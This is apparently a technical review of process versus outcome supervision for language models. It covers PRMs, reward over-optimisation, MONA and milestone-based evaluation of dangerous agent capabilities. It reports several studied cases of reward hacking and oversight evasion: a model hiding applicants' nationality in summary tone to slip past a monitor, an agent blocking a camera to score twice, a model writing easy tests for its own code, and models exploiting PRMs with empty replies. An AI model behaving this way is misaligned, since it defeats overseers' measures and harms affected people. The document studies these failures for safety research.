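Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they gave the model a few examples, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people.

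For each of 1,319 test problems, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human annotators then looked for reasoning mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers from each of the main systems.

| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
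| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, although outcome supervision needed only a few words of human input per problem. Flawed reasoning was much more common with outcome supervision. In one problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model multiplied six masks by two because "there are 2 days in a day", and still got the correct answer of 12.

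The figures for reasoning are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors that both annotators saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that either saw. The 11.4% is likewise the average of 4.8% and 18.0%. The last two rows are the most direct test of a PRM against an outcome reward model, since they differ only in the method of choosing, but the gaps between them are too small to show which is better.

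One reason for the similarity is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its scores matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels, which recorded only whether the final answer was right, 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-supervised model to earn high scores from such a reward model, instead of rewarding correct answers directly, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not hold in other fields. A wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, but manipulating a customer might improve the customer's rating.

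Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. Starting from GPT-4, they trained a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model, then had each choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The PRM chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, an improvement of about 8% over the outcome reward model, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

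They also tested 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. These exams came out after OpenAI assembled the training data, so the model can't have memorised the questions.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained three sets of models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large PRM than from checking the final answer, because the PRM rejected many solutions that had reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

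These results need not conflict with DeepMind's. In the smaller experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and a clear advantage appeared only as the number of step labels grew. Uesato and colleagues had labels for 1,560 solutions, while OpenAI had them for 75,000. But Lightman and colleagues graded solutions only on their final answers, so their study has no rate of reasoning errors to compare with the earlier study's. They also used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

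### The return to outcome rewards

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming largely from automatic checks of its final results. DeepSeek had tried PRMs, and its paper on the model gives three reasons for dropping them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search.

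Developers have much less need for a proxy when a program can check answers automatically. The program can grade millions of answers, so developers can reduce the noise in outcome rewards by collecting more of those rewards. This works well where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics problems with known answers, but much less well for advice or long-term plans.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back problems that automatic checks had removed, because PRMs are opaque and models can exploit them. It proposes using programs to check single steps, for example by testing whether a step's output has the declared type. A model can't get an output of the wrong type past such a check, but an output of the right type can still be wrong.

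Step rewards can still help small models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using an outcome reward, a process reward, or a mixture of the two. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a human-written solution, with a penalty for excessive length.

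| Reward | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap between process and outcome rewards is about five standard errors, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Random variation between training runs could add to that uncertainty. It may even explain why the mixture with 10% process reward did worse than outcome rewards alone, although Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals. The process reward also used more information, since it required a worked solution to every problem.

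The more accurate model produced fewer logically well-formed solutions. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from process-only training were well formed, compared with 40% from outcome-only training and 60% from the mixture with 90% process reward. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which credits process rewards with more valid steps. Solutions from process-only training were also the longest, and many contained contradictions. Each step can match a correct calculation while the steps together fail to form an argument. The sample is small, but the result illustrates that a score for steps is itself only a proxy for good reasoning.

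Fan and colleagues found that outcome feedback can train a model to check steps well. They had a model read a solution, reason about it, label each step, and judge whether the whole solution was correct. They rewarded it only for getting the overall verdict right. Training on 3,200 solutions raised one four-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored every other trained PRM in the comparison, including those trained on human step labels. It also outscored GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which scored about 79 without special training. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9.

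Their explanation is a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

information about steps ≥ uncertainty about the verdict − uncertainty due to errors − uncertainty left once the steps are known

Suppose half the solutions are correct and the model can't predict which ones before it reasons, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, errors account for 0.29 bits. If the steps fully determine whether the solution is correct, the reasoning must contain at least the remaining 0.71 bits of information about the steps.

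The bound doesn't guarantee that the model can find the mistake, because reasoning that showed only whether some step was wrong, and not which one, would also satisfy it. The evidence that the model locates errors comes from the test scores. That evidence is weaker for agents using tools, where a task can succeed despite a bad step. On a test of finding agents' first errors, the same training raised the model's accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

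### Is outcome supervision statistically harder?

An algorithm that learns from outcomes has to work out how much each step contributed to the outcome. Jia and colleagues studied whether this requires much more data than learning from each step's reward. They consider a fixed set of past attempts, each with H steps. Each step earns some reward, but the learner is given only the total.

The method estimates the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates. Suppose some attempts take step A and then C, while others take B and then C. If C leads to the same situation in both cases, the difference between the totals shows how much better A is than B, even though nobody scored A or B separately.

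With n attempts, the error in the estimated total reward of a new strategy is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C measures how well the data represent the new strategy. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new strategy takes an action in a situation to how often the past attempts did.

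Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose past attempts chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and a new strategy always chooses the first action. If earlier choices don't affect later situations, each action is at most twice as common under the new strategy, so C is 2. But the full sequence of 20 actions is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common. Before this result, it seemed that learning from totals might require data in proportion to the larger number.

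Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, H. These factors can be large. At a fixed C, the bound allows the data requirement to grow with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as many attempts. Process supervision also needs more data for longer tasks, so not all of this increase comes from using outcome supervision.

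The result also depends on strong assumptions. The past attempts must be independent and come from one fixed strategy, and what happens next must depend only on the current situation and action. Each attempt's total reward must equal the sum of its true step rewards, and the true reward function must be among the functions the algorithm searches. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds when a model collects new data as it learns, as in most reinforcement learning for reasoning.

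Language models fit the assumptions poorly for another reason. If the situation is all the text written so far, two different solutions never reach the same situation, and the comparison between A and B above becomes impossible. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each word or word fragment counts as a step, coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole texts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a statistical advantage for step labels in OpenAI's experiments.

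It also doesn't cover wrong reasoning that still leads to the correct answer. The face-mask solution got full marks for its outcome, so no number of similar outcomes would have exposed the mistake. Someone who cares about the reasoning itself needs to check the steps.

### The safety argument

The safety case for process supervision is that a capable system rewarded for a measured result might raise it by corrupting the measurement. The result, such as a customer's rating or a company's reported profit, is itself a proxy for what people want. This argument has little to do with how much data process supervision needs. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Holden Karnofsky and the research organisation Ought to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

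Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that people should judge a system by whether each part of its work makes sense. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had deployed one before. A process-based business adviser would learn to recommend actions that a well-informed supervisor expects to work, without waiting for the results, whereas an outcome-based one would learn from whether its past recommendations made money. Ought says a process-based system can help with decisions whose results take decades to arrive, and has no measure of results to exploit.

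Uesato and colleagues illustrate the effect on incentives with the example of an assistant that learns from user satisfaction. If training rewards the assistant for its total satisfaction score over many conversations, it can raise that score by gradually steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, and later ratings don't affect the reward for earlier actions, changing users' preferences doesn't increase the assistant's reward. The assistant might still change them by accident, but training wouldn't reinforce this.

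Scores for each step don't provide this protection on their own. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from later steps as well, so an early step that makes later ones easier to exploit still pays. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by changing what each step is trained to maximise:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

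MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of where it leads

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer thinks ahead, but training gives the model no credit for what actually happens later.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods with identical step rewards. In their first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for the share of tests its code passed. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1 point for correctness, but the code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the first reward alone, which is 1 for both, so the model has no reason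 to make the tests easier.

The results matched this reasoning. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests, even as its measured reward rose. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. This held on average over ten training runs of each method.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

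With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never flagged a problem. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, confirming that it used this information. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it made no difference.

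It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment was a simple simulation in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The more future steps the training took into account, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but they still found a planning distance at which it succeeded without blocking the camera.

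The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the decision. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy, so the hidden signals returned. A PRM that learns from sampled continuations has the same weakness, since its scores also depend on whether a model reaches a rewarded result. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such automatic labels. Using them is the cheapest way to build a PRM, but it gives up much of the safety benefit. Developers who want that benefit need judgements that don't depend on the results.

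### What approval costs and what overseers can judge

Lightman and colleagues hoped that process supervision would spread because it improved performance as well as safety. Their PRM did choose better answers, but only among mathematics solutions, where good steps usually lead to right answers. Using MONA, by contrast, means knowingly accepting a lower measured reward. In 2016, the program AlphaGo won a game of Go partly through a move that leading players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a program trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it.

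Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they expect developers to detect and correct most exploitation. They intend it for much more capable systems that could find strategies people can't evaluate. But a developer who relies on outcome rewards until then may find it hard to switch. Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure, and expects strong pressure to train systems that way.

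The other main objection is that overseers may not be able to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. A program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. If the overseer approves bad steps, MONA trains the model to take them.

MONA doesn't prevent a model from exploiting its reward within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right outputs without solving the problem. A model can also gain approval by flattering or misleading the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough to evaluate accurately and smaller than any action that could cause unacceptable harm. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for a highly capable system, which might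 do a great deal of harm in a single action.

An overseer who can't judge a step could consult someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market. This lets the model use more strategies, but it can bring back the original problem. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary, correctly predict that the application would earn a high reward, and raise its price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why traders valued it.

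Even perfect approval would remove only the incentive that comes from this part of training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could still pursue a plan over several steps because of other goals it may have acquired earlier. They cite Richard Ngo's argument that a model can learn to plan towards its own goals even when its training rewards only the next step.

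## What happens when models are trained on step scores

Rewarding intermediate steps was known to cause problems before anyone trained language models this way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing ability and had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

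The game counted every target correctly, so a more accurate scorer would not have helped. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy, which can happen when shaping rewards aren't differences in a potential function between states. A process reward model (PRM) can have the same problem, and its scores can also be wrong.

### How the true score rises and then falls

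Over-optimisation means optimising for a proxy past the point where the outcome stalls or worsens, even though the proxy keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for reward models that predict which of two responses a person will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the larger reward model.

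One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as once-rare responses become common. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true score changes by

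best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at a gain of 0.6 when the proxy chooses among about 147 responses (d = 2). With 60,000 responses (d of about 3.2), the gain has fallen to 0.4, although the proxy's score is still rising. At d = 4, the chosen responses are no better than the original model's.

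Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak true score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

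Adding more comparison data increases the true gain only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting model. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97–99% of the variation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 22%. The result also implies that developers should increase K only in proportion to ln M, since going further risks over-optimisation.

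### Why extreme errors are worse than mild ones

If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to true quality, they would slow the gains but not reverse them. The falling curves therefore need another explanation, such as errors that are larger or more common among unusual responses.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model's average reward can grow without limit while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero and its true quality stays where it began. This can happen when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

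Suppose one response in a million mistakenly gets a score of 1,000, and the rest average about zero. A model that learns to give such a response 1% of the time has an average reward of 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the original model. If one response in 100 million gets a score of 100,000, giving it 0.1% of the time raises the average reward to 100, at a KL divergence of 0.01. In both cases at least 99% of the model's responses are the same as before, so users would notice hardly any improvement. By contrast, if scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an average reward of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 10.

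A limit on KL divergence therefore protects against mild errors but not extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising harder can raise true quality indefinitely, if quality has no upper limit. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality. The two reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous.

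A bounded reward rules out this extreme case. PRMs usually score each step between 0 and 1, but the sum has no upper limit if a model can keep adding steps. Even a bounded score can be close to its maximum for worthless solutions.

### High scores and wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with PRMs as the only source of reward. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. They recorded whether the model's final answers were right but did not use that information in training.

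| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What the PRM estimates | Chance of eventual success | Whether each step is correct |
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward reached in training | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Correct answers | 3–4% at best | 0% |
| What the model learned to write | Elaborate, wrong solutions | One sentence with no mathematics |

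Tiwari and colleagues summarise these results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, although they describe the Skywork rewards only as exceeding 0.8.

The two models failed in nearly opposite ways. The model trained with the Skywork PRM produced long, fluent reasoning that looked like progress towards an answer. The model trained with the Qwen PRM came to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence doesn't attempt the problem, it contains no error for an error-detecting PRM to penalize.

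To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had solutions to 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Solutions from the untrained model scored 0.246 on average and those from the trained model 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered their score to 0.472, removing 43% of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% isn't necessarily a gain in correct reasoning, since accuracy had stayed close to zero during training.

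When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions in an earlier test, scores from a larger Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average, which suggested that style hardly mattered. Training evidently led the model to favour phrasings that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A PRM can therefore look robust on ordinary solutions and still be easy to exploit.

The choice of exam probably made the failures more severe. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), the same small model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems, even after training with checked answers on easier ones. A model that can't solve the problems gains little reward from trying, so exploiting the PRM may be the only way to raise its reward. These failures show that near-perfect PRM scores can accompany near-zero accuracy, but not how often this would happen on problems the model could solve.

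### Using the lowest step score

Suppose a ten-step solution has one bad step scored 0.1 and nine steps scored 0.9. The scores add up to 8.2 and average 0.82. Adding ten more harmless steps scored 0.9 would raise the sum to 17.2 and the average to 0.86, but the lowest score would still be 0.1. Rewarding the lowest score therefore removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. With the sum, training collapsed at the 25th update. The model learned to discuss the problem without solving it, because the PRM gave such steps high scores. By the 80th update, its average accuracy on five tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

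When training used the lowest step score, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when trained only on checked answers. It also needed about 30% as many updates to reach a given accuracy on one of the tests. But around the 270th update, the step scores rose sharply while accuracy fell. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't account for whether anything follows. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

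Scoring a response by its lowest step score discourages padding and gives full weight to a wrong step, but it can't penalise a missing step. Tiwari and colleagues used the Qwen PRM with this scoring, and the model they trained still learned to write almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues then added checked final answers for a tenth of the problems. Training remained stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. Most of that improvement came from one test, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Accuracy on the other four rose by only 0.6 points on average, so preventing the collapse is a more convincing benefit than the higher average.

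Even this mixture failed when the researchers trained another model with double the weight on step scores. Performance collapsed at the 365th update, within a few updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Adding a filter that marked such solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to produce kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

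### Fading and gating step rewards

Developers can withdraw step scores partway through training if the scores help at first and do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent to edit film trailers. One language model scored the agent's individual actions, and a program, a different language model or both judged the finished work, depending on the task. When the step reward's weight stayed constant, the reward kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks and the quality of its work fell. The agent reasoned at excessive length and repeated unnecessary tool calls.

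| Reward | Overall score | Score on the longest task |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Outcome plus fading step reward | 0.447 | 0.293 |

The fading reward reached zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates. It helped most on the longest task, where an agent took more than 60 turns to reach a result. On the three shorter tasks, it made little difference compared with outcome rewards alone. Fading also requires someone to decide when the step scores have stopped being useful, and they can't tell that from the scores.

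Another option is to make step rewards depend on a checked final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes agents that earned rewards for separate actions on web pages and kept filling in form fields but never submitted the form. Rewarding steps only in successful attempts removes this incentive. But an untrained agent may never succeed, and would then get no reward to learn from. The guide therefore recommends waiting until the agent has started to succeed before making step rewards strictly conditional on success.

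Agrawal and colleagues use the gate differently. For each problem, the model writes several solutions and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only those results. If all are wrong, the check can't distinguish between the solutions, so training uses the PRM to compare their steps. If all are right, training doesn't use the PRM, because the model has already solved the problem.

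Gating prevented most of the damage that the PRM did on its own. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on multiplied PRM scores solved 14.2% of a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 39.8% when trained only on checked answers and 41.6% with gating. The 1.8-point gain over checked answers alone is well within chance error for a test of that size, so the results are stronger evidence that gating prevents harm than that the step scores help.

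The gate also makes training depend on the PRM for the hardest problems, where its scores are least reliable. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 46% of problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on easier problems but much less well on the harder set. They acknowledge that a consistent bias in the PRM can still affect training on problems where every attempt fails.

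### Milestones that a program can check

A developer can replace judgements about each step with a short list of events that must happen before the task can succeed. *What Broke & Why* recommends checking the state that an agent has reached instead of the text of its actions. For example, an agent that tries to save a file should earn the reward only if the saved file exists.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used milestones to train agents that operate phone apps. A language model reads a successful attempt and lists its important stages, such as pressing the search button. It revises the list when the agent discovers a better route. The agent has to complete the milestones in order and is rewarded for each only once, which would have stopped the boat from earning points by circling.

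In successful attempts, only the actions that complete a milestone earn the extra reward. Failed attempts earn partial credit based on the share of milestones completed. The milestone rewards fade as training continues, so the final result has more influence.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 32.8% of the 116 phone-app tasks in the AndroidWorld test. Training raised this to 44.0% with milestone rewards, 39.7% with outcome rewards and 36.2% with scores for each step. The gap between milestone and outcome rewards is about five tasks, but a smaller model showed a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

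These milestones are less secure than a check of the phone's state. The system compares a description of the agent's action with the text of the milestone and accepts it if the two are similar enough, so an agent might get credit for pressing a button that did nothing. Checking the state would fix that, but an accurate check isn't enough, since the boat's targets were real events that the game recorded perfectly. A milestone must also give credit only once and lie on a route to the outcome. Someone has to know those routes in advance or, as in this system, wait for the agent to succeed at least once.

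### Stress-testing a PRM before use

Developers could look for weaknesses in a PRM before training a model on its scores. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started with correct solutions and searched automatically for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. They tested the Qwen PRM on grade-school problems and harder competition problems.

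| Problems | How step scores were combined | Successful edits found | Largest rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school | Average | 44 | 0.29 |
| Grade-school | Lowest | 1 | Not given |
| Competition | Average | 41 | 0.23 |
| Competition | Lowest | 19 | 0.02 |

Using the lowest score protected much better against exploits on the easy problems. On the harder ones, it reduced the size of the exploits more than their number. Results for one PRM don't carry over to others. A second PRM had hundreds of weaknesses by the same definition, but none raised the score by more than 0.005.

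Shihab and Afrin then trained the Qwen PRM to give the discovered edits lower scores and searched again on problems they had not used for the repair. The number of problems on which they could exploit the PRM fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the run. The largest rise in score shrank from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, still more than half its original size. All the exploits used for the repair came from one family of edits, so it is unclear whether the repair works against other kinds.

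Testing 96% of the known kinds of attack can leave more than 4% of the risk, because the most severe weakness could be among the untested kinds. In a simulation with 576 kinds, repairing 96% left a weakness 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. To bound the worst case, Shihab and Afrin must also assume that every possible attack is close to a tested one and that similar attacks have similar effects, which nobody has established for natural language.

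Tiwari and colleagues also stress-tested their PRMs with an automated search for text to add to flawed solutions. The search raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger Skywork model reached only 0.35, and the Qwen PRM's score did not rise at all. Yet the Qwen PRM gave a perfect score to a reply with no mathematics in it. Both groups' searches began with full solutions, while the model being trained could abandon the solution entirely. Passing a stress test is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is safe to train on, though failing one is a good reason not to use it.

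### Keeping some measures out of training

Penalising reasoning that looks suspicious can teach a model to conceal that reasoning. The experiments support the safer practice of monitoring at least one trustworthy measure without training on it, and stopping training when that measure falls or fails to rise while the rewarded score improves.

Cheng and colleagues saw the collapse at the 270th update because they tracked final-answer accuracy, which was not part of the reward. From the step scores alone, training would have seemed to be going unusually well.

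When no program can check the answers, scoring solutions with a second PRM may reveal the problem. Agrawal and colleagues trained models with one PRM, then scored the models' solutions with another, Math-Shepherd, as well.

| Training method | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM scores only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Gated PRM scores | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

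The model trained only on the first PRM's scores scored much higher than the gated model on that PRM, but close to zero on Math-Shepherd. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the gated model's higher Math-Shepherd score as better reasoning. Since both models got about the same small share of answers right, the scores are stronger evidence that the first model exploited its PRM than that the gated model reasoned well. A second PRM may also make the same scoring errors as the first, particularly if both were trained on similar data.

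The main drawback of the rule is that the model can't learn from whatever the developer holds back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding checked answers to the reward prevented the collapse. A developer with few checked answers therefore has to decide how many to use in the reward and how many to save for detecting trouble. If each check takes hours of an expert's time, the developer may have to accept a less capable model or less reliable detection, or pay for more checks.

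The alarm also needs precise and frequent measurements. If the model solves about half of 500 held-out problems, the accuracy figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a single reading could easily miss a two-point drop. The second collapse in Cheng and colleagues' work took only a few updates, so a check every 50 updates could have come too late to prevent it.

A held-out measure also becomes less reliable when people use it to make choices, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. If a developer keeps changing the training method until the measure stops showing a problem, the final method may still have a problem that the measure can't detect, even though the measure was never part of the reward. A developer who wants an unbiased final check therefore needs another measure that hasn't influenced any of these decisions, and has to replace it once it has influenced one.

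## Milestones in tests of dangerous capabilities

Milestones are useful in testing as well as in training. Before releasing an AI agent, a developer may want to know how likely it is to complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring money and servers for itself or breaking into a company's network. If the agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a few hundred attempts will probably all fail, and the rule of three then gives only a loose upper bound on its success rate. A count of failures also doesn't show whether the agent got stuck at the first stage or the last.

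### Multiplying success rates

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator divides a task into milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a starting state in which the earlier ones are already complete, and runs the agent from there several times. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, the estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of the separate success rates:

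P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that the agent completes the second milestone when it starts with the first one complete.

Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent completes each 10% of the time, so its chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who ran the whole task 400 times would have only a 4% chance of seeing a success. If the evaluator instead divided the 400 runs equally among the starting states for the four milestones, each milestone would have about ten successes. Each estimated success rate would then have a standard error of about 30% of its value, and their product would have a standard error of about 64% of its value. That is still imprecise, but matching it would take about 24,000 runs of the whole task.

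The milestone method saves runs because success on the whole task is rare. Højmark and colleagues prove that its estimate never has a higher variance than the estimate from whole-task runs if each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would. Under that condition, the milestone method uses more runs in total, although each covers only part of the task. With the same total number of runs, it can be less precise on easy tasks. For two milestones that the agent completes 90% of the time, 100 runs of each give a relative standard error of 4.7%, compared with 3.4% for 200 runs of the whole task.

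### Where the runs start

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of multiplying success rates in this way to multilevel splitting, a simulation method from 1951. To estimate how often a particle passes through a thick shield, a physicist can simulate many particles and save the state of each one that gets a quarter of the way through. The physicist then starts several new simulations from each saved state, saves the ones that get halfway, and continues to the far side. The product of the success rates at each stage estimates the chance of getting through.

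Splitting gives the right answer on average because each new simulation starts from a state that the process itself reached. Phuong and colleagues instead started their agents from "golden" solutions written by people. Suppose an agent leaves its files tidy half the time when it completes a milestone. It completes the next milestone 20% of the time from tidy files and never from untidy ones. Its true success rate on that next milestone is 10%, but an evaluator who always supplies tidy files will measure 20%. Repeated over three later milestones, this error would make the estimate eight times too high. The estimate can also be too low, if the agent works better with its own files than with someone else's.

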